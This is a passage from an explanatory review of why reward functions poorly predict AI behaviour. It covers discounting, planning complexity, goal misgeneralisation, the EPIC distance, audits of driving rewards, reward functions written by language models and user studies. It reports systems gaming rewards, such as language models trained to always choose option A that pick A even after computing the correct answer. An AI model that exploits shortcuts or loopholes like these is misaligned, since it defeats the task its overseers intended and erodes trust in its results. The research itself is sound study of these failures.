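The behaviour that the original formula produces also depends on the roads. The formula scores the 15 km detour above the 10 km direct route, but suppose ice on the detour could cause a crash just before arrival. At a crash risk of 20%, the detour still averages 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 11 points, so the taxi should take it. At 30% it averages 9, so the direct route is better. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar case on a small grid, where the best route runs beside a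 "cliff" with a penalty of 4 points. If the grid is slippery, the best route for the same reward function moves away from the edge and accepts a penalty of 1 point to avoid the risk of falling.

Changing the discount factor can reverse a system's choice even when the environment stays the same. Suppose a system can get either 5 points after one step or 8 points after five.

| Discount factor | 5 points after one step | 8 points after five steps | Better choice |
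|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.50 | 0.9⁵ × 8 = 4.72 | Wait for 8 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 | 0.85⁵ × 8 = 3.55 | Take 5 |

The choice switches at a discount factor γ of about 0.889. The rewards alone therefore don't determine the choice, and a reader who also knows γ must raise it to the fifth power to work out which option is chosen. The shaping in the corridor also depends on γ, because the potentials cancel only if the extra rewards and the training use the same value.

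### Working out the best behaviour

A reader who knows the formula, the discount factor and exactly how the roads behave must still work out which policy scores best. Given a list of every state, standard methods can find that policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the list. But people describe situations by variables, such as whether the light is red or a pedestrian is waiting. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) explains that such descriptions typically stand for exponentially many states. Thirty yes-or-no variables give 2³⁰ states, just over a billion.

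In the worst case, computation time grows exponentially too. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning under uncertainty is EXPTIME-complete when variables describe the states and the number of steps is unlimited. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no method can solve every case in polynomial time, whatever the answer to P versus NP.

Even when a system has few states, its behaviour over many steps can be hard to compute. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that the problem solved by a standard planning method, which works backwards from the last step, is EXPTIME-hard when the number of steps is given in binary. Finding a short description of the behaviour can also be hard. *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* shows that, for several ways of writing plans, deciding whether a plan exists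 within a given length is PSPACE-complete, and no one knows a polynomial-time method for any problem that hard.

These results concern the hardest cases, and driving around a particular town may not be one of them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that actions often affect only a few variables, and that planning methods can often exploit such regularities. Worst-case results also don't show how good an approximate answer a fast method will find. In experiments, people can predict behaviour from small reward functions. But the difficulty also affects the company's training, which may not produce the best policy, so a reader who calculated that policy could still mispredict the taxi's behaviour.

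### Systems that learn a different goal

A system can also be highly competent at something other than its objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained system generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

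The reward function was correct, and anyone who had read it would have expected the system to go for the coin. But during training, getting the coin and running to the right earned the same points, so the rewards did not favour learning one over the other. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new surroundings keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different reward. The qualification "appears" is needed because several goals can fit the same behaviour. They ran further experiments to check whether the system was heading right or towards the wall at the end, and the results favoured heading right.

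In another of their tests, a system learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases that counted. In a third test, the system earned points for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although collecting them all first earned it no extra points.

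The failure in CoinRun was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the system learned to find the coin anywhere when its position varied only within the last fifth of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reported correct behaviour from a system that never trained with rewards on the altered levels, although it could keep learning on them.

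The first two remedies require the designer to know which coincidence to break. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that ordinary training may not break it unaided. Suppose a simulated mouse gets 1 point for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that mouse. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training on this task went wrong unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of mazes.

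Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose instead training on the mazes where the system falls furthest short of the best achievable score. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more and more mazes where the cheese is not in its usual place. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem, provided that the designer can train on these revealing mazes and reward the right behaviour there. The practical versions worked on the cheese task when only 1% of mazes were revealing. But on a version of the keys-and-chests task, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable score poorly.

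Language models show the same pattern. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. On new problems with the answers shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% for the same model trained on shuffled answers. Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. A language model acting as judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a stricter check that compared only the final numbers found it in 19%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn the shortcut of choosing A. All the models were small and are now at least a year old, so the rates may not hold for the largest current models.

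More training on shuffled answers only partly repaired the damage. In two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, the model still chose A on about 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions. A company that checked only maths might have missed this.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They first taught a small model two habits: answering questions labelled A while refusing those labelled B, and the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The setup is artificial, but it shows that rewarding correct answers in one context can teach a model to stop giving them in another.

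Better labels would not necessarily help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained on labels that are always correct. The system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they predict different labels only in cases that would fool the engineer.

Behaviour in new surroundings can still be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained systems to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then had them choose between objects in 276 different pairs. The systems' preferences were mostly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences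 from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A simple model of the training history predicted the choices fairly well, even for types of training it had not been fitted to. These results are encouraging for researchers, although the study tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze. The results also suggest that an outsider who wants to predict a system's behaviour needs its training history as well as its final objective.

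### Comparing reward functions

Since formulas can differ in appearance and agree in effect, researchers have built tools that compare them directly. The best known is the EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues designed to work without training a system on either formula. For every step, the method subtracts the average reward for leaving the first state and adds the discounted average reward for leaving the second, plus a constant. Any shaping by potentials cancels out. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted sets of rewards over a chosen range of steps, and the distance is

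D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result lies between 0 and 1. The corridor's original and shaped rewards are at distance 0, because they differ only by shaping.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance between two reward functions limits how much reward a system can lose by training on one when the other is the true one. The limit is loose, since at a discount factor of 0.99 it is at least 1,600 times the distance multiplied by the typical size of a reward. *STARC* (2023) argues that it also limits the wrong quantity, because people want to know how much they might lose relative to the total reward they could have had.

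The distance also depends on which steps the tester includes. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a single place, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The distance was 0.00005 on steps from an expert's routes, which never go near that place, and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movement. A system trained on Mirage did far worse than one trained on the true reward, with an average return of about −30 instead of −5.

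EPIC is useful to an engineer who has two reward functions and a simulator, or to an auditor who wants to know whether a company's new formula differs in substance from its old one. The passenger has only one formula. She would like to compare it with her own idea of a good trip, but nobody has written that idea as a function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward function is rarely available outside benchmarks.

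She could ignore the formula and watch the taxi instead, but Skalse and colleagues showed in their work on partial identifiability that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended use. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user likes A best, then B, then C, while the system has learned to rank C above B. As long as A is available, the system goes there and nobody can see the difference. If A closes, the system goes to C, the user's last choice.

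## Audits of published objectives

Anyone who has a system's formula can use arithmetic to check it for plain mistakes, even though the formula alone doesn't settle how the system will behave. Knox and colleagues did this for research on autonomous driving. They gathered 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at a top conference or journal in robotics or machine learning, and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They picked 10 for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors for missing details.

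### Eight checks

They examined the reward functions with eight "sanity checks". A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 5 is flawed, and one that fails check 6, 7 or 8 may be flawed. The right-hand column shows each check applied to the taxi, which earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 20 for a crash.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | The taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that they are harmless | The extra 0.1 points for keeping to the middle of the lane |
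| 2. Mismatched preferences | A run that people agree is worse but that scores higher | On a long trip, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | A break-even crash rate that people would not accept | One crash every 20 km |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that a trained system shows and the formula rewards | The 15 km detour |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | Arrival, comfort, traffic law |
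| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A repair-cost term would penalise the same dent as the crash term |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights that the designer tuned until training went well | Raising the 20 to 50 because the trained taxi crashed too often |
| 8. Incomplete description | No discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | A company that publishes only the formula |

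The taxi passes the second check only on short trips. Crashing halfway through a 50 km trip scores 25 − 20 = 5, which is better than staying parked.

### What the driving papers rewarded

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought that 2 more arguably did. The papers rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised changing lanes or steering anything but straight. These incentives can encourage reasonable driving, but a penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

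Shaping can be harmless if it takes a safe form, such as potential-based shaping. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated its extra rewards from its true ones or discussed whether the extra rewards were safe, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these two reported a side effect, in which its racing cars missed the best line because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track. Knox and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement, since papers rarely state which rewards are ends in themselves.

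All 10 closely studied reward functions also lacked at least one of the eight aims on the audit's list, such as fuel use or the passenger's experience. This result is even less conclusive, because nobody has settled which aims a driving objective must include.

The audit found no catastrophic loopholes, such as a car that circles forever to collect points for progress, probably because designers had already tuned them away. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted their weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward function to one learning algorithm and one length of training, and that its effects with others are unknown. They accept the practice for shaping rewards, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what the task is. A published weight may therefore reflect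 what helped one algorithm learn rather than how much the designers cared about the thing it multiplies.

In their plainest test, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for only nine of the ten papers, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

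| Task and year of paper | Penalty for the crash itself | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (2017) | 0.00002 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving by commands (2018) | 100 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Car-racing game (2018) | None | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 10 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
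| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 50 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| City driving on a precomputed path (2020) | 1 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | About 2,326 | −120 | About −2,342 | −31 |

The size of a penalty means almost nothing until it is compared with the rewards. In the 2018 paper on driving by commands, a collision subtracts 100 points. The car gains points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h it makes up the 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. In the 2017 paper, the car gains one point per metre, and the term for total collision damage cancels only 0.02 millimetres of driving.

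A safe trip scores highest under all nine reward functions, so these numbers don't mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. The fault matters when the car can't finish safely or when driving cautiously lowers its score. The calculations depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and they omit the papers' discounting. Knox and colleagues expected other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results, which seems likely because seven crashes score hundreds of points or more above the parked car.

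### Break-even crash rates

Two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than parking. By the continuity axiom, there is some probability p of a safe trip at which the gamble of driving is exactly as good as parking:

G(parked) = p × G(safe) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This p is the indifference point. For the taxi on a 10 km trip, the calculation has four steps.

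1. The returns are 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and 5 − 20 = −15 for a crash halfway.
2. Putting them into the equation gives 0 = 10p − 15(1 − p), so 25p = 15 and p = 0.6.
3. At that probability, the taxi completes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 safe trips for every crash.
4. Those 1.5 trips cover 15 km, and the taxi drives another 5 km before it crashes, which makes 20 km per crash.

Suppose a taxi makes five trips, three of them safe and two ending in a crash. It scores 3 × 10 − 2 × 15 = 0, the same as if it had stayed parked, and covers 40 km. Any taxi that crashes less often than once every 20 km therefore scores better by driving than by parking, even though a penalty of 20 sounds strict beside a reward of 1 per km.

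Knox and colleagues compared such figures with police-reported collisions in the United States. Their most lenient comparison was with a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose risk they estimated by multiplying a sober teenager's by 37. Their estimates imply roughly one collision every 2,000 km for the drunk teenager and every 75,000 km for the sober one. The taxi's penalty would have to rise from 20 points to about 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and about 75,000 to match the sober one.

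None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. For the intersection task, the method gives p = 0.83, or about five safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 km. The strictest reward function, for driving through a crowd, had a break-even rate of one crash every 1.02 km. Its crash penalty grows with the square of the car's speed and exceeds 2,300 points even at a walking pace. But the car also loses a point every second, so it loses 120 points by parking until the two-minute limit and only about 31 on a safe trip. A trip with some risk of a crash can therefore score better on average than parking.

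In the appendix of their preprint, Knox and colleagues mistakenly give the return for this crash as −515.71, leaving out the speed term. Their final figure of 1.02 km is still right, because they calculated it from the correct return of about −2,342. Evidently, even specialists looking for errors can make one in a three-term formula.

One of the nine tasks was a racing game, so the standards of real roads don't apply to it. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and Knox and colleagues call them very rough bounds.

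One argument for lenient penalties is that heavy ones can prevent learning. Early in training a car drives terribly, so under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn to stay parked, and then never improve. With a penalty of 75,000, a beginner taxi that crashes every kilometre would score better by staying parked. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or set the true penalty at an acceptable level, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it to the full value as the car improves. They add that no single lenient penalty would solve the problem, because whether a penalty keeps a car parked depends on how well the car currently drives. Their answer is sound in principle, but they had not shown that it works in practice, and they list this as future work.

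They also suggest choosing the true penalty by expressing every aim in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of taxi travel were worth $2, one death would cancel out the value of 5.8 million km of travel. Passengers could at least dispute the weights in such a formula, even if they found it distasteful.

### Regulators' measures

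A break-even rate is easier to judge than a weight of −20 because it has the same form as the figures regulators use. A passenger could compare the taxi's 20 km per crash, or about 12 miles per collision, with a company's record on the road.

The regulators' measures also have weaknesses. Critics of California's miles per disengagement point out that it does not account for how difficult the roads were, which version of the software was driving, or how bad the outcome would have been if the safety driver had not stepped in. Some of these criticisms also apply to miles per collision. Miles per fatality removes the doubt about severity. Knox and colleagues note that each of these measures covers only two of their eight aims, distance and the avoidance of one kind of bad event. A company could improve all of them without making its cars more comfortable, more law-abiding or cheaper to run.

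More detailed measures are hard to write. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route completed. They found that a taxi that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found several faults. The simplest safety term deducts a fixed amount for any collision, so it penalises a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and doesn't penalise a near miss at all. Terms for speed or distance can reward a car for driving away from its destination. Nine of the reviewed papers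 had no term for comfort, and none adapted its reward function to the driving context.

Most of the papers added the terms of their objectives together. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that if a car loses points for every moment it waits behind an obstacle blocking the road, it may eventually lose fewer points by crashing into the obstacle than by staying put. They also observe that a fixed crash penalty looks easy to understand but is often hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of every other term. They recommend ranking rules by priority instead of weighting them.

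The review did not repeat the calculations of crash and parking returns. It found no framework for validating reward functions other than the eight checks, which it considers hard to apply. It argues that nobody can verify by hand that a reward function never encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. This criticism is fair for the loophole check, but not for the indifference point, which can be calculated from only three returns.

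There seems to be no later audit that applies the checks to a new sample of driving papers. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator, but its aim is to catalogue their methods, rewards and measures.

Recent reward functions cover more aspects of driving. The one in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) deducts points for speeding, harsh acceleration and coming too close to a collision, but its crash penalties are still small. The car earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses between 1 and 4 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, so even the largest of these penalties cancels only four goals. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give 0.25 points per waypoint and deduct at most 2 points for a crash at the same speed,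 equal to the reward for eight waypoints.

Both papers draw the size of the penalty at random for training. Sisask et al. do this to fill the simulation with varied drivers, and they give the car most of the chosen weights as an input. These penalties therefore don't specify how a finished car should drive. Someone still has to choose a value before the car goes on the road, and a reader who has only the published range can't tell how cautious that car will be.

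In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a risk-aware reward function cut a simulated car's collision rate in dense traffic from about 62% to 38.8%. That is a large improvement, but the car still crashes far too often to carry passengers. Shi and Knox intend their design procedure to prevent redundant terms, reward hacking and mismatched preferences from the start.

### Reward functions written by language models

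Language models now write reward functions too. A model reads a task description and writes a reward function, a learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the function based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, compared six published methods of this kind on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Most searches ran for five rounds of eight candidates, with one policy trained on each of the 40 candidates. The model never saw the reference reward, the reward function supplied with each benchmark.

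The study then tested whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of its authors watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how fully the robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. Ratings from two people who know the tasks well and know the study's purpose are weak evidence for any general claim about people's judgement, but some of the results hardly depend on fine distinctions.

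Nine of 67 policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The robots flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand to test whether the training algorithm was to blame. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the nine. The fault lay in the reference reward, which experts had written. For walking, it multiplies scores for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, but has no term for taking steps.

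A robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on its reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

The agreement between human ratings and benchmark scores also varied widely. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

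| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moving objects (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm caring for a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 |

The two low figures seem to have opposite causes. The humanoid received credit under the benchmark even though the raters could see that it was not walking properly. With the patient, the raters' judgments were more favourable than the benchmark's scores, because the arm held a plausible pose and the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target, which the benchmark measured. The raters also agreed with each other less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83).

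Simple automatic checks did not help much in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. In some trial runs on the robot-arm tasks, a program tested whether each new reward function scored an expert's run above a random one, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates. The researchers also measured the EPIC distance between the machine-written rewards and the reference reward, but this distance had almost no overall relation to how well the trained policies scored.

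Other studies report better results for particular methods. *RDA* (2026), which introduced one of the six methods, reports that having a model watch the trained robot made the robot's behaviour match instructions much better, including on humanoid tasks. In the comparison, this method scored well on humanoid benchmarks, but no method was consistently both successful and natural on them. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted failures across 20 tasks with robot hands. With Eureka, another of the six methods, 10.4% of the reward functions led to high scores when the robot had failed the task, and 21.2% gave the robot nothing useful to learn from. A newer method reduced these shares to 4.7% and 12.6%.

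Even a detailed description of an objective may not be enough for a language model to reproduce it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested this by having one language model read the code of a true reward function and describe it in great detail. A second model wrote a new reward function from the description, and the researchers compared how the two functions ranked 500 simulated runs. When the true reward was the average speed of traffic, the rankings agreed perfectly, scoring 1.00. When it traded speed against safe distances, agreement fell to 0.17. On an insulin task that put health first, the detailed description gave 0.21, only slightly above the 0.16 with no description of the objective.

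Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raised agreement on the insulin task to 0.84 by having a language model choose between pairs of imagined outcomes and fitting the weights to its choices. The same method reached only 0.20 on the traffic trade-off. They leave open whether people could make such choices sensibly, since some of the imagined outcomes could never happen.

### Who can carry out an audit

Specialists carried out all of these audits on research code, not on products on sale. The failure rates can't be applied to commercial taxis, whose designers may be more careful or may not use a single reward function at all. The specialists also did not ask any passengers what they would have noticed. A patient passenger could do the arithmetic in the taxi example, but she would have to think of comparing a crash with a parked car, and seven research teams published reward functions that fail that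 comparison.

An end user would also need more than the formula. Only 1 of the 10 closely studied papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues relied on the authors to answer questions, which a company might not be willing to do. The complete description was in the paper on driving by commands, in which a car that crashes halfway scores 16,900 points more than a parked one. Because the description was complete, outsiders could find this flaw without help.

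## Experiments with people who write and read objectives

Audits can find faults in finished objectives, but they don't show how people make those faults or whether a layperson would notice them. To study both, researchers have given people small tasks and counted how often they could write a correct objective or predict what an existing one would produce.

### Experts writing reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write rewards for a game called Hungry Thirsty. A simulated animal spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is for it to be hungry for as few steps as possible. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and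 at every step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty.

Participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer gives 1 point for every step on which the animal is not hungry and 0 for every other step. All the available learning algorithms could learn from these numbers.

The expert participants came from four US research universities, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to try out rewards, train systems on them and revise. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it kept the animal as well fed as the simple rule would. In layouts with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions passed, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners.

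One participant's failed attempt looks reasonable at first:

| State of the animal | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The participant had ranked the four states from best to worst and given them numbers in that order. But the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever.

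A rough calculation that ignores discounting shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the animal is lucky enough to reach it without getting thirsty. It eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back, earning 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water instead, it can earn up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points in the same time. If the food is only three steps away, the same trip takes 16 steps and earns 7.9 points, compared with at most 4.8 at the water, so a designer who tested only this layout would see nothing wrong.

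The mistake is to judge each state by itself, when the system adds up the points from every step. Most of the experts (83%) described choosing their numbers this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One expert who mentioned it said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the animal would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the paper lists this participant's own reward function as giving 0.5 points for that state.

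Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping rewards, although the task did not need them. On average, they each tried about four reward functions. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

Booth and colleagues also tested an objection from the driving audit, that trial and error fits the rewards to one learning algorithm. They call this overfitting. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected an earlier function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, which is only four steps per run, so some of the 15 may have lost little. But in one case, with one algorithm, the animal went about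 28 steps per run without hunger under the rejected function and about 0.2 under the chosen one.

The same problem appeared when no person was involved. Booth and colleagues trained systems on 5,196 reward functions for the game and ranked the results, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Someone who learned which weights worked best at 0.99 would have almost no idea which worked best at 0.8.

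These results come from one artificial game and a one-hour session, mostly with students. Engineers at a company would have more time, and colleagues to check their work. But they would also have to choose far more than four numbers, and their goal would be less definite.

### Checking rewards against preferences

One possible remedy is to compare a reward function with someone's judgements about whole runs, which people may find easier to make than judgements about single steps. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two runs, or which of two gambles between runs, is better, and does this for many pairs. The coefficient measures how often the returns put the pairs in the same order:

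σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number that are tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

The paper's example is a driving task with four prospects:

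| Prospect | Average return | Rank by return | Rank by a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| A crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four prospects make six pairs. The reward function's ranking differs from the person's only on whether parking is better than the gamble, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That pair is probably the most important of the six, because it determines whether a dangerous car should drive at all. The coefficient weights all pairs equally, so a reward function with a serious fault can still score fairly high.

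To test whether the score helps, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, drawn from those that Booth's participants had written. The practitioners also saw videos of 12 runs and an expert's ranking of them, and picked the reward function that better matched the ranking. The researchers then trained systems on both functions to see which function led to better performance at the task. Without the score, the practitioners chose the better function 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw each function's score, and 95% when a chart comparing the two rankings was added. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

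The help in this experiment was unusually good. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no mistakes or changes of mind. As a result, the coefficient practically gave the practitioners the answer. They reported less mental effort with the coefficient, but the study didn't count the time a real expert would need to rank the runs. Three of the 11 practitioners made no mistakes even without help.

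In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners with advanced degrees the harder task of tuning eight weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose between pairs of landings. All participants could see the returns that their current weights gave to each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Systems trained on these six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. Those who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.

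The samples were tiny, and the success rates varied greatly within each group. In the group of five, the average and its standard error were both 0.20, as they would be if one reward function were nearly perfect and the other four nearly useless. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand remained too laborious, and then had a program learn the rewards from the expert's choices.

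### People without training

Rani and colleagues found that laypeople had some success with objectives, even though experts do badly on a task with four numbers. Their study is the best direct evidence against the claim that end users can't understand objectives. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI, and asked half to read objectives and half to write them.

The study used three settings: a robot carrying a suitcase around a workspace, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. Each setting had six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. Every participant worked with two kinds of objective, goals and reward functions, which short videos explained. A goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end. A reward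 function was a table of scores for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot held the suitcase.

The readers saw an objective and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93.33% of the time for goals (42 of 45 answers) and 91.11% for rewards (41 of 45). Guessing would have given 33%. Each of the 15 readers answered only three questions of each kind, so the two results differ by a single answer. Readers took about as long with rewards (91 seconds) as with goals (83 seconds) and found the two about equally demanding mentally. But they rated their own success lower with rewards, and 80% said rewards were harder to interpret.

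Both scores were so close to 100% that the test was too easy to reveal much of a difference between the two formats. Showing three videos also removed much of the work, because a participant would have seen the taxi's detour as one of three options, whereas the passenger who reads the reward function has to think of it herself.

Writing was harder. The writers watched a video and had to produce an objective that would lead to the same behaviour. Rani and colleagues ran this test in three versions:

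| Version | People | Answers of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also showed when facts became false | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| One setting, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Goals did badly in the main study because participants tended to list everything that happened along the way. If the robot picked up the suitcase and put it down again, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though this was no longer true at the end. Once the videos showed when facts stopped being true, the difference nearly disappeared.

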